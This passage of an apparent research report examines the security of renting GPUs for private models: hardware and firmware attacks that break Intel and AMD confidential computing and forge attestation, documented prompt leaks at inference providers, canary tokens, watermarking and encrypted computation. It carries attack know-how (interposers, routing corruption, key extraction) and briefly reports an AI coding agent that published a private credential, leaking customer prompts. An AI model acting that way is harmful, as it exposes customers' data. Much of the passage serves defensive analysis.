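WireTap passively records encrypted memory traffic and matches repeated ciphertexts to known values, as in the yes-and-no example. The researchers recovered the key that signs SGX's attestation reports, and anyone with that key can forge reports that pass for those of a genuine enclave. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000.

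Battering RAM, an interposer that costs less than $50, changes what the processor reads. It behaves normally while the server starts, then makes two different addresses lead to the same memory cell. The delay gets it past the startup checks for duplicate addresses, as Shen and Qin (2026) point out in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. The attackers could read and write protected memory in plain text on SGX and falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for computing between parties who distrust each other, explains that the attacker falsifies attestation by replaying the saved state of another confidential VM.

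Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that both attacks on SGX work only on third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4. TDX came with later processors, so neither attack reached it. But AMD's Milan processors also use DDR4, and Nvidia lists them for use with confidential GPUs. A host can therefore pair an H100 with a Milan processor and use Battering RAM to falsify the processor's attestation.

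### TEE.fail reaches current servers

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access and control of the host's operating system, both of which a marketplace host has.

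On Intel machines, attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single program, which signs with a key specific to the processor. Chuang and colleagues recovered that key by watching one signing operation. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a renter who insisted on fully patched hardware would have accepted it. Intel says the affected DDR5 processors are the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6, which include both Intel families on Nvidia's list.

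The attack on AMD was less complete. AMD signs attestation reports in a separate security processor, and TEE.fail did not recover the signing key. It did recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. The attack worked even with ciphertext hiding, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory. The host of such a machine could steal the private keys that a renter's job uses for HTTPS or SSH.

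The TEE.fail attack can read memory but not change it. It also has to slow the memory down to suit old laboratory equipment. This makes the attack easier to notice, but that helps the renter little if only the host can notice it.

### Valid attestation for an unprotected job

The stolen Intel key is more useful to an attacker than any one secret in a VM, because renters decide whom to trust by checking attestation. When a renter's key server requests attestation, a host with the stolen key can create a new key pair on an ordinary machine, write a processor report containing the expected software fingerprint, and sign the report with the stolen key. The signature is valid, so the server sends the decryption key for the weights in a form that the host can decrypt.

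The host also needs a GPU attestation report, but it can use one from another machine because the report doesn't show which VM controls the card. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

In a demonstration on dstack (Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX VMs), a notebook service and a chat interface for a language model both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE. A host could presumably use one genuine GPU to pass attestation for many unprotected ones.

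How much this matters for a service depends on who can access its machines. Targon, unlike Phala, openly accepts outside hosts. An outside host with a stolen Intel key could pass Targon's TDX check unless Targon combines that check with others.

A dishonest host can sometimes also pass off another machine's processor report as its own, without stealing a key. If nothing ties the report to one connection, the host can forward the renter's request to an honest machine and send back the genuine answer. In a conference talk, Sardar (2026) listed seven ways to tie a report to a connection that uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Sardar marked all the example implementations as vulnerable, including Meta's AI system, which the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

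Contrast ties the report to a random number and the server's public key, much like the key exchange described earlier. This link is useful only while the private key stays inside the VM, so an attack that extracts keys from memory breaks it.

### DDRop

In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop, an attack that drops writes to DDR5 memory. The old value stays in place, and the processor later accepts it as current, as in the password example. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier attacks only read data.

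The parts for each device in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labor and development. The paper reports that installation takes minutes and that the rest of the attack runs in software. The device runs at the memory's full speed, so it doesn't cause the slowdown that can reveal TEE.fail. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the startup firmware.

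TDX encrypts each VM's page tables, which record where the VM's memory is, and puts them under the control of Intel's trusted software. When that software clears space for a new table, DDRop can discard the write and leave the attacker's old data there. The attacker's VM can then reach any address in the machine's memory. How much the attacker gains from this depends on how the host has set up TDX.

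In the default mode, called logical integrity, the researchers read a victim VM's memory. They also switched a victim VM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy everything in plain text. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the VM kept running with its attestation status unchanged. A renter who attests the machine regularly, as Nvidia recommends, would see nothing wrong.

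TDX also has a stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, and De Meulemeester and colleagues report that it prevents one VM from tampering with another's memory. That mode doesn't stop an attacker from rewriting the launch measurement, or software fingerprint, of a VM they started themselves. The attacker can therefore give a backdoored VM the fingerprint of the renter's own image, and the processor signs the report with its genuine key.

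| DDRop result on Intel TDX | Default mode | Stricter mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a victim VM's memory | Yes | No |
| Switch a victim VM into debug mode | Yes | No |
| Give the attacker's own VM a false fingerprint | Yes | Yes |

A renter who releases keys only after attestation gains little from the stricter mode. If the host can start an altered copy of the renter's VM and get the key server to send that copy the key to the weights, it doesn't have to break into the original.

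DDRop also works against SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The forged attestation is specific to TDX.

### Breaking AMD's protection without opening the case

Some attacks don't need an interposer. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, USENIX Security 2026) breaks SEV-SNP with software alone. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine, but must control the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the server. A host who owns the server can control both, unlike a cloud customer.

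An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which carries each memory request to its destination. The UEFI sets some of the routes. AMD doesn't trust the UEFI, so its security processor is supposed to check those routes before switching SEV-SNP on.

Schlüter and colleagues found that a malicious UEFI could misdirect the writes the security processor uses to set up the RMP, so that the table no longer kept the hypervisor out of the VM's memory. The researchers could then read and change that memory, switch on debugging and forge attestation reports. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD has since fixed the flaw.

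After the fix, a team at ETH Zurich published another attack of this kind, Mior, in November 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes it as "yet again corrupting the routing on the Infinity Fabric". The attack sends the security processor's writes to an expansion card that the attacker controls. The team used a graphics card, which every GPU host has.

According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor, the newest AMD generation tested. The team suspects Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also vulnerable but couldn't test them. Skyfall, published the same week by ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. It recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, although the researchers had altered that VM to pause at the right moment.

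Milan has a deeper problem. AMD derives each firmware version's signing key from a secret root seed in the chip, by hashing it again for each step back to an older version:

*s*(*i* − 1) = Hash(*s*(*i*))

Someone who breaks old firmware can't calculate the keys of newer versions, because nobody can reverse a hash. But Shen and Qin extracted the root seed using only software, which let them calculate the keys of every version. The firmware version in a Milan attestation report therefore no longer proves anything.

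AMD can't replace the startup code involved because it is permanently built into the chip. Shen and Qin reported the theft of the seed in April 2026. AMD's expert replied that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. That disclosure does little to protect a renter, because the host chooses the firmware and can load the old version with the flaw. A key server can avoid the problem by refusing Milan processors.

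| Attack | Access besides control of the host's software | Cost of equipment | Protection broken | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Passive DDR4 interposer | About $1,000 | SGX | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Active DDR4 interposer | Under $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Plain-text memory on SGX; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Passive DDR5 interposer | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation key; keys used inside AMD VMs |
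| DDRop | Active DDR5 interposer | $159 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | On TDX, memory contents and false attestation |
| Fabricked | None | None | SEV-SNP | Memory contents and false attestation |
| Mior | A PCIe device, such as a graphics card | None for a GPU host | SEV-SNP | Memory contents and false attestation |

### Physical attacks are outside the guarantee

Intel and AMD don't dispute that interposers work. In its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel also excludes them, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). Memory encryption does stop simpler physical attacks. Someone who pulls out a memory module and reads it elsewhere gets only ciphertext.

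Fabricked and Mior are different because AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and the UEFI as potentially malicious. AMD acknowledged the flaws in both cases and issued or scheduled fixes.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a guarded data center. An attacker has to get past locks, cameras and coworkers, and the company running the building has a reputation to lose. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article on TEE.fail, describes the physical protections at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust. DDRop weakens the argument a little, since a technician needs only one short visit. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention interposers planted during delivery and authorities who compel access.

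For an anonymous host, the same exclusion removes most of the guarantee. The renter wants to keep the host out, but the host owns the server and can spend months alone with it. Nobody else reviews the camera footage. The host can practice on the machine before listing it, leave the interposer in place and wait for a valuable job. Chuang and colleagues observe that many projects use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator, but the chip makers exclude the case where the operator is the attacker.

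Cost won't deter such a host either. At Targon's example rate of $2.90 an hour, a server with eight H200s earns enough in about seven hours to buy DDRop's parts. A stolen Intel key costs more to obtain, but the host can reuse it for every later job. Lack of expertise is a greater obstacle, though DDRop's board designs, firmware and attack code are public. Confidential mode still protects against a host who would copy a file but wouldn't tamper with hardware, which probably describes most hosts.

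### Updates, revocation and binding the GPU

Software updates help against the attacks that need only software. AMD lists new security firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated August 12, 2026. It planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Hosts get this further firmware only after the server maker has built it into an update, so some machines will stay exposed well into 2027. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published more than 50 security advisories in November, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

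Stopping the interposer attacks requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption of existing processors, and the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building in protection against physical attacks. The report appears to concern AMD's Versal programmable chips, not the EPYC processors in GPU servers.

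Binding the GPU's report to the processor's would stop a host from borrowing a GPU elsewhere, but not a host who can forge the processor's report and owns a confidential GPU. That host can run Nvidia's driver on an unprotected system, negotiate the session keys with the real card and obtain a genuine GPU report. The weights then pass through the driver in plain text. The binding is still worth having, but its security depends on the processor's attestation.

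Revocation works only after someone discovers the theft of a key. If Intel learns that a host has extracted a processor's key, it can revoke that processor's certificate, and key servers that check for revocation will reject the certificate, but a careful thief gives Intel no reason to look. DDRop doesn't involve a stolen key, because the genuine processor signs the false fingerprint. Intel could distrust every affected processor generation, but that would also shut out the honest operators who use those processors.

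Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public registry of attestation keys, where duplicates could expose someone who uses one identity for many machines at once. But the registry would not reveal a host who uses a stolen key only in place of the machine it came from.

### Proof that a machine is in a known data center

Because the chip makers leave physical security to whoever runs the building, some projects now try to prove which building a machine is in. Network timing is too coarse to identify a building.

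The simplest method is a list of approved processors. Each processor's attestation reports include its unique identifier, so a renter, or a data center on the renter's behalf, can list the processors known to be in secure rooms and have the key server refuse all others. The server then rejects reports signed with a key stolen from an unlisted Xeon, because they include that Xeon's identifier. Chuang and colleagues write that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or other location checks.

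Intel offers a related service, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an organization signs a statement that it owns a particular machine. According to Rezabek and colleagues, this shows who owns the hardware but not whether the owner has altered the hypervisor.

Their own design, Data Center Execution Assurance, tries to answer both. It combines the processor's report with one from the server's TPM. On a bare-metal server, it works as follows:

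1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers.
2. When a server starts, the TPM records fingerprints of the firmware and the hypervisor.
3. The system creates a signing key that works only if those fingerprints match the approved ones.
4. The confidential VM includes a fingerprint of that signing key in its own attestation report.
5. The renter checks both reports, the certificate and the link between them.

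Step 4 is meant to prevent what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match proxy attack, in which a host runs the VM at home but forwards all TPM requests to an honest server in a data center. Each report is genuine, so without the link the renter couldn't tell that they came from different machines. The researchers proved the design secure under their assumptions and built it on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. AMD's processors don't yet record enough about running software to support it.

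Rezabek and colleagues exclude the attacks in this section by assuming that nobody can forge the processor's signature, that nobody tampered with the server before it reached the data center, and that the provider won't attack the hardware. A forged processor report could contain whatever link the verifier expects, so the design also needs a list of approved processors, which the provider can supply.

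Many marketplace hosts keep their own servers in leased racks. The location proof would be correct for such a machine, but the host may be allowed to visit the rack and open the case. The renter needs to know that nobody who wants the data has access to the hardware. A certificate from the building's operator establishes that only if the operator also keeps the host away from the servers, or at least supervises every visit.

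These methods mostly give the renter a reason to refuse a machine in a private home. To get around this, Rezabek and colleagues suggest having an independent body certify privately owned servers that have tamper-evident cases and record every intrusion. The host would then have to send the machine to someone else for inspection and could no longer open it unnoticed.

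## What leaks have been documented?

Researchers carried out the attacks in the previous section on their own test machines. The leaks that came to light at AI companies in the second half of 2026 had simpler causes, such as a missing password or a seller who switched on logging. They occurred at inference providers, which run AI models to answer customers' requests, rather than at GPU marketplaces.

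None of these leaks is a proven case of a host copying a renter's weights. In the closest case, resellers on home internet connections kept customers' prompts and tried the passwords they found in them.

### Why a clean record proves little

Vast.ai's six years without a known major incident don't rule out unnoticed thefts. Even if someone notices a theft, the marketplace may ban the host without telling anyone.

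Suppose hosts have committed *m* thefts, and each has an independent chance *d* of becoming public. The chance that no case is on record is

(1 − *d*)^*m*

A lack of known thefts is weak evidence that few have occurred without an estimate of *d*, the chance that a given theft comes to light. If *d* is 1 in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 thefts would come to light. If *d* is 1 in 100, that chance falls below 1%.

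### Two million prompts with bait in them

Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique fake secret, known as a canary token. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the tokens revealed breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

The secrets were unique web links and keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys belonged to an empty account that Dragos monitored. Each secret went into exactly one request, so any later use of it identified the route that had leaked it (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*).

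The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest of the three breaches to mid-July. In the largest, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of the requests before running a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived.

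The thief tried some keys within hours, searched for stored files and passwords, and attempted to create new user accounts to keep access. The thief almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which passed through the same systems.

None of the three providers knew about its breach until Dragos reported it, even though each ran its own servers and could read its own logs. Renters have no such logs, so *d* is probably very small for a marketplace theft.

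Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store the prompt or the answer after processing the request. The flag doesn't stop an intruder from copying the prompt when it arrives.

### Sellers who read what came through

Other leaks needed no break-in. On one AI marketplace, each request goes to the seller offering the model at the lowest price. Dragos found sellers who undercut the others and logged what customers sent. Those it could trace appeared to be private individuals. One, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts, tried by hand to log in as root, and tested several of the fake AWS keys from the same computer.

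Dragos tested inference resellers, which may not own GPUs and received prompts rather than private models, so its findings don't show how often GPU hosts steal. Its finding about motive does apply to hosts, though. Vast.ai argues that hosts have little reason to look because finding anything valuable takes effort, but in Dragos's test at least one person made that effort by hand for a few passwords. A GPU host also has more to find than a reseller, since the renter's files and weights are on the machine.

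### Privacy settings and the companies behind them

Many customers reach inference providers through OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of more than 80 companies. In *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the news site anoni.net points out that a setting such as zero data retention (ZDR) binds only the company that receives the request. Every later company on the route can still see the whole prompt.

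Customers often don't know who those companies are. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify. One router was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace with the logging sellers without telling its customers. Its operator has since told Dragos that this has stopped.

The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Moore doesn't name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". Prompts sent to US providers that resell the lab's models set off the same scraper.

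MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, published a believable explanation for similar behavior on November 24. Its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, and automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes where it has confirmed the behavior, and says it found no sign that prompts or answers reached third parties.

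It would not explain what happened to another planted prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, someone posted its secret link in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link on six devices. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters to the provider, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), some of the withdrawals were precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter plans to run its own canary tests and check whether providers forward requests to others.

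OpenRouter didn't name the providers it removed, and they aren't necessarily the three that Dragos found breached. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Atlas Cloud has told customers who used certain MiniMax models on its platform to treat any secret they sent as exposed.

### Two leaks at confidential providers

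Phala, one of the three removed providers, rents out confidential GPUs and sells inference that runs only in TEEs. By Miller's count, TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, so they are overrepresented among the removed providers relative to their traffic. One case is too few to suggest that they are less safe than other providers, but it does show that choosing a TEE-based provider doesn't guarantee confidentiality.

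Miller reports that the breached Phala server was handling real traffic in a developer bypass mode, which developers use to test software without the usual protections. The attacker also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

Phala had some warning before the breach, because Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems, with production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. The breach also lost Phala most of its inference traffic. OpenRouter had supplied that traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and has sent none since November 11.

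Between November 6 and 8, 2026, an attacker ran code inside the TEE at NEAR AI, another provider of confidential inference, even though the protection was on. NEAR AI serves models with SGLang, an open-source program that does the same job as vLLM. SGLang can accept new weights while it runs, and the way it handles them can allow incoming data to run as code. An administrator's password is supposed to guard this function. According to Miller, NEAR AI never set one, so the only barrier was a proxy, a program that filters requests from outside. The proxy had a bug, and the attacker got a request past it.

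In NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the company says that on November 8 the attacker could have observed requests on that server as it processed them, including confidential ones. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded:

- account details of about 100 users of a discontinued chat service
- chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE

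NEAR AI has fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced the affected credentials. It contacted the users whose accounts or agents it knew the attacker had accessed. As of November 10, it had not said whether it also contacted people whose requests went through the affected server, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026).

Attestation could not have detected this flaw, because it was in the expected software. NEAR AI's report concerns requests and personal data, but if a renter had run a private model on SGLang the same way, the weights would have been in the same TEE, where the attacker could reach them.

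### What the auditors missed

NEAR AI publishes its code and settings so that anyone can check them. A company called teemoon reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had released since July. In August its reviewers noted that the control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy separated those functions from the internet. By teemoon's own account, its audits missed both steps of the attack, which used a function that could run code and a bug in the proxy.

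Miller considers this typical. Many of these services build on dstack, Phala's toolkit, which the security firm zkSecurity audited in 2025. Miller knows of no other professional audit of the software, and of no provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in it. Volunteers do most of the checking. They collect a machine's attestation evidence and look for anything the host can configure that changes what software runs, or what that software can reach, without appearing in the attestation.

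Volunteers were also slow to notice a problem at Venice, which resells confidential inference. A customer there sends an encrypted prompt along with a public key for encrypting the answer. The key is sent unencrypted, and Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request. An insider, or someone who had broken into Venice, could substitute their own key and read the answer. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November 2026, after four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed it.

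Public code and valid attestation therefore give a renter less assurance than they seem to. They let someone find a flaw, but an attacker can read the same code, and at NEAR AI the attacker found the flaw first. A renter who builds a confidential VM from standard parts has the same problem, even if the host is honest.

### Careless operation or an unseen host?

These incidents support two views of the danger. One is that most leaks come from ordinary carelessness, as GPUFlow argued about rented GPUs. The Phala and NEAR AI incidents both fit this view.

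In *Security event* (2026), Together AI, a large inference provider, notified customers of an incident involving some of their prompts from June and July. According to Faisal (2026), *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company had saved samples of prompts for software testing. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that private collection into public code, and an intruder used it to download the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

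Other AI hosting companies had breaches at about the same time. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists one at Lightning AI and another at Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. It doesn't give the causes, so these cases show how common breaches had become but support neither view.

The other view is that the larger danger is a company or person the customer never sees. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, describes the zero data retention (ZDR) flag as "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", and advises customers to choose specific providers they can vouch for. Rašić goes too far in saying that there was no security breach, since Dragos found three. But the sellers who logged prompts and the router that secretly forwarded traffic did not involve a breach, because the customer's data went straight to the people who misused it.

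| Incident | What leaked | Cause | Could a TEE have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest breach in the Dragos study | Prompts | An intruder copied requests on arrival | Yes, if customers had encrypted prompts so that only the TEE could read them |
| Marketplace sellers | Prompts, including passwords | Sellers logged requests | Yes, unless the seller could break the TEE |
| MiniMax | Links in prompts | Its own security monitoring opened them | Only if the attested software left the monitoring out |
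| Together AI | Samples of prompts | A coding agent published a credential | Only if the attested software kept no samples |
| Phala | Prompts | A server ran in bypass mode | Yes, according to Miller |
| NEAR AI | Account and agent data; possibly confidential requests | A flaw in software inside the TEE | Not the exposure of requests |

Some leaks are much easier to discover than others, so counting the rows doesn't show which danger is larger. An intruder who steals AWS keys usually tries to use them, which triggers the canary, but a host can copy a model and run it at home without triggering any alert. Published incidents will therefore overstate the share of leaks caused by carelessness, perhaps by a lot.

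For a company that sends prompts to well-known providers, carelessness is probably the bigger problem, and it explains most of the cases with a known cause. But an anonymous host running private weights already has access to them, so it could steal them without anyone making a mistake. The host may also be careless, which exposes the renter to both risks.

### Planting secrets on a rented machine

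A renter can use the same trick as Dragos and leave a fake AWS key in a plausible settings file, with a different key for each host. If someone uses a key, the renter knows which host leaked it. It is best to copy the file over by SSH, because a key saved in the marketplace account could also have leaked from the marketplace.

The same idea works for data. A renter can add an invented customer to each copy of a customer list, with an email address that exists nowhere else. Any message to that address means someone has used that copy.

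An alarm doesn't prove that the host is guilty, because the thief could be an intruder or a previous renter who left malicious software behind. But it is reason enough for the renter to stop using the machine and replace every real secret that was on it.

The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. Let *q* be the share of hosts who copy renters' files and *t* the chance that such a host tries out a key. If a renter plants keys with *n* different hosts and nobody uses one, then with 95% confidence

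*q* · *t* < 3 / *n* (approximately)

With no alarm from 300 hosts, *q* · *t* is below about 1%. But if only one thief in ten would try the key, as many as 10% of the hosts could still be copying files. A thief who wants models has no reason to touch an AWS key, and an experienced one may suspect a trap. Alarms can also come late. Thieves in the Dragos study tested some keys within hours, but the link on Feishu surfaced after more than three weeks.

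Even so, a study of this kind would be cheap to run on GPU hosts, since 300 one-hour rentals at 40 cents an hour cost $120. It would measure only snooping that leads someone to use a password, but we would still learn more from it than from the marketplaces' clean records.

### Marking the weights

To detect the theft of a model, the renter can put a watermark in the weights. A common method is to train the model to give odd, fixed answers to a few secret prompts. If a suspicious model appears for sale, the renter sends it those prompts. When an unrelated model has a chance *ε* of giving any one of the planted answers, its chance of giving all *k* of them is

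*ε*^*k*

assuming that the prompts are independent. With *ε* at 1% and five prompts, that is one in ten billion, which would be strong evidence that the model came from the renter's.

A single watermark shows where the model came from but not who took it. To identify the host responsible, the renter has to give each host a copy with its own secret prompts. For a large model, this means storing many large files, but 100 versions of the 34 MB adapter take up only 3.4 GB. The renter has to train each version a little more on a trusted machine. Traceable copies also raise a host's chance of getting caught, which makes reputation and contracts somewhat more effective deterrents if the host knows about the tracing.

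A thief may be able to weaken the planted answers by training the model further, and someone who obtains copies from two hosts can average their weights to blur both marks. The renter also has to find the stolen model and be able to send it prompts, so the test doesn't work if the host uses the model only in private.

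## Can weights and data be protected without trusted hardware?

Cryptography can hide a renter's prompts from the host of an ordinary GPU, but it slows a language model by a factor of about a thousand or more, and most of the fast schemes leave the weights readable. Splitting a model between machines or scrambling its intermediate results adds much less overhead, but researchers have recovered prompts almost perfectly from both. For most renters, the practical alternative is to send the host nothing secret.

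### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without having the key. If Enc(*x*) is the encrypted form of *x*, the host can compute

Enc(*x*) + Enc(*y*) → Enc(*x* + *y*)

*w* · Enc(*x*) → Enc(*w* · *x*)

where *w* is an ordinary, unencrypted number. A language model mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. A host that has the weights can therefore run the model on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer that only the renter can read.

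Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation. After a fixed number of multiplications, the host has to restore that capacity in a slow step called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured 0.37 seconds per bootstrap on an H100. With GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, the host took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt. Generating one token then took 544 seconds, including 1,072 bootstraps. For the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, they project 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token.

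Processing an encrypted prompt is getting faster. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues took 366 seconds to run 128 encrypted tokens through Llama 3 8B on one H100 (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*). In November, You, Yang and colleagues did it in 94.5 seconds (*TurboFHE*, 2026). An unencrypted run has to read 16 GB of weights from memory, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds, so the encrypted version is still roughly 20,000 times slower.

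The method needs no special hardware, which would suit a peer-to-peer marketplace. A single RTX 4090 took 133 seconds in You and colleagues' test.

However, all three systems leave the weights unencrypted on the server. They were designed for a customer who wants to keep a prompt secret from a company running its own model, whereas a GPU renter often wants to hide the model. In principle, the host could multiply encrypted inputs by encrypted weights, but this is even slower, and encrypted weights take up far more memory.

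### Splitting a secret between hosts

Secure multi-party computation divides a calculation among several parties so that none of them sees the data. It often uses additive secret sharing. To share a secret number, the renter gives host A a random number and host B the number that makes the two add up to the secret. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, here 100, so the shares 77 and 37 represent the secret 14, because 77 + 37 = 114 wraps around to 14.

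Suppose a renter has two secret inputs, 14 and 25, and a tiny public model that computes 3 times the first plus 2 times the second:

| | Host A | Host B | Sum, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 77 | 37 | 14 |
| Second input | 60 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 × first + 2 × second | 51 | 41 | 92 |

Each host applies the model to its own shares, and the renter adds the two results to get 92, the correct answer. Host A sees only 77 and 60, which it would have been just as likely to receive for any other inputs.

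The renter can share the weights in the same way, which hides both the model and the prompt. The hosts then have to multiply one secret by another, which requires random helper numbers prepared in advance and an exchange of messages. Many of the model's other steps use comparisons, which require messages even when the weights are public.

In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran 64 tokens through Llama 3.1 8B in 10.6 seconds, using two workstation GPUs as the two parties. They treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Each run also used 160 GB of one-time keys, which took another 6.6 seconds to generate. The paper assumes that a separate dealer supplies these keys. A renter who supplied them over a 1 Gbit/s line would need 21 minutes to upload the keys for one run.

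A slow connection between the hosts also adds time. Ma and colleagues project that BERT-base, a much smaller model, would take 9.9 seconds over a 400 MB/s long-distance link, a speed few home connections reach, compared with 1.1 seconds on their own setup.

The protection also fails if the hosts collude, because A and B can read everything by combining their shares. On an anonymous marketplace, a renter can't tell whether two hosts know each other or are one person with two accounts. Two rival cloud companies are a safer pair. The renter's own computer can also be one of the parties, but it must then do part of the work and exchange large amounts of data with the host. When Ma and colleagues tried BOLT, an older two-party system, it exchanged 58 GB to process 128 tokens with BERT.

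### How the running times compare

Older measurements on larger models show slower speeds. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, the three-party system PUMA takes about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system that runs on ordinary processors.

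For comparison, Lin and Zhang assume that a home graphics card generates about 100 tokens per second for a single user, or one every 0.01 seconds.

| System | Hardware | Task | Time | Hides the prompt from the host? | Hides the weights from the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | One home card | Generate one token | 0.01 seconds | No | No |
| Kanpak and Unat | One H100 | Generate one token, GPT-2 small | 544 seconds | Yes | No |
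| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | Read 128 tokens, Llama 3 8B | 366 seconds | Yes | No |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | Read 128 tokens, Llama 3 8B | 94.5 seconds | Yes | No |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX 4090s | Read 128 tokens, Llama 3 8B | 35.5 seconds | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Two RTX PRO 6000s | Read 64 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 seconds, plus key generation | Yes, unless the hosts collude | Not by default |
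| PUMA | Three parties' machines | Generate one token, 7B model | About 5 minutes | Yes, unless the hosts collude | Yes, if the renter shares them too |
| BumbleBee | Two parties' processors | Generate one token, 7B model | About 8 minutes | Yes | No, only from the customer |

Confidential mode typically slows a single H100 by 4% to 18%. Cryptographic methods are much slower, which is why Chrapek and colleagues in 2025 called TEEs the only pragmatic way to protect language models. Newer running times don't change that conclusion for anyone who needs answers in seconds. But homomorphic encryption has an advantage over a TEE when the host is the adversary, because the key never reaches the host's machine and an interposer on the memory bus can't capture anything useful.

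A batch of a few hundred short, very sensitive documents might justify the wait. A chatbot would not.

### Keeping some layers at home

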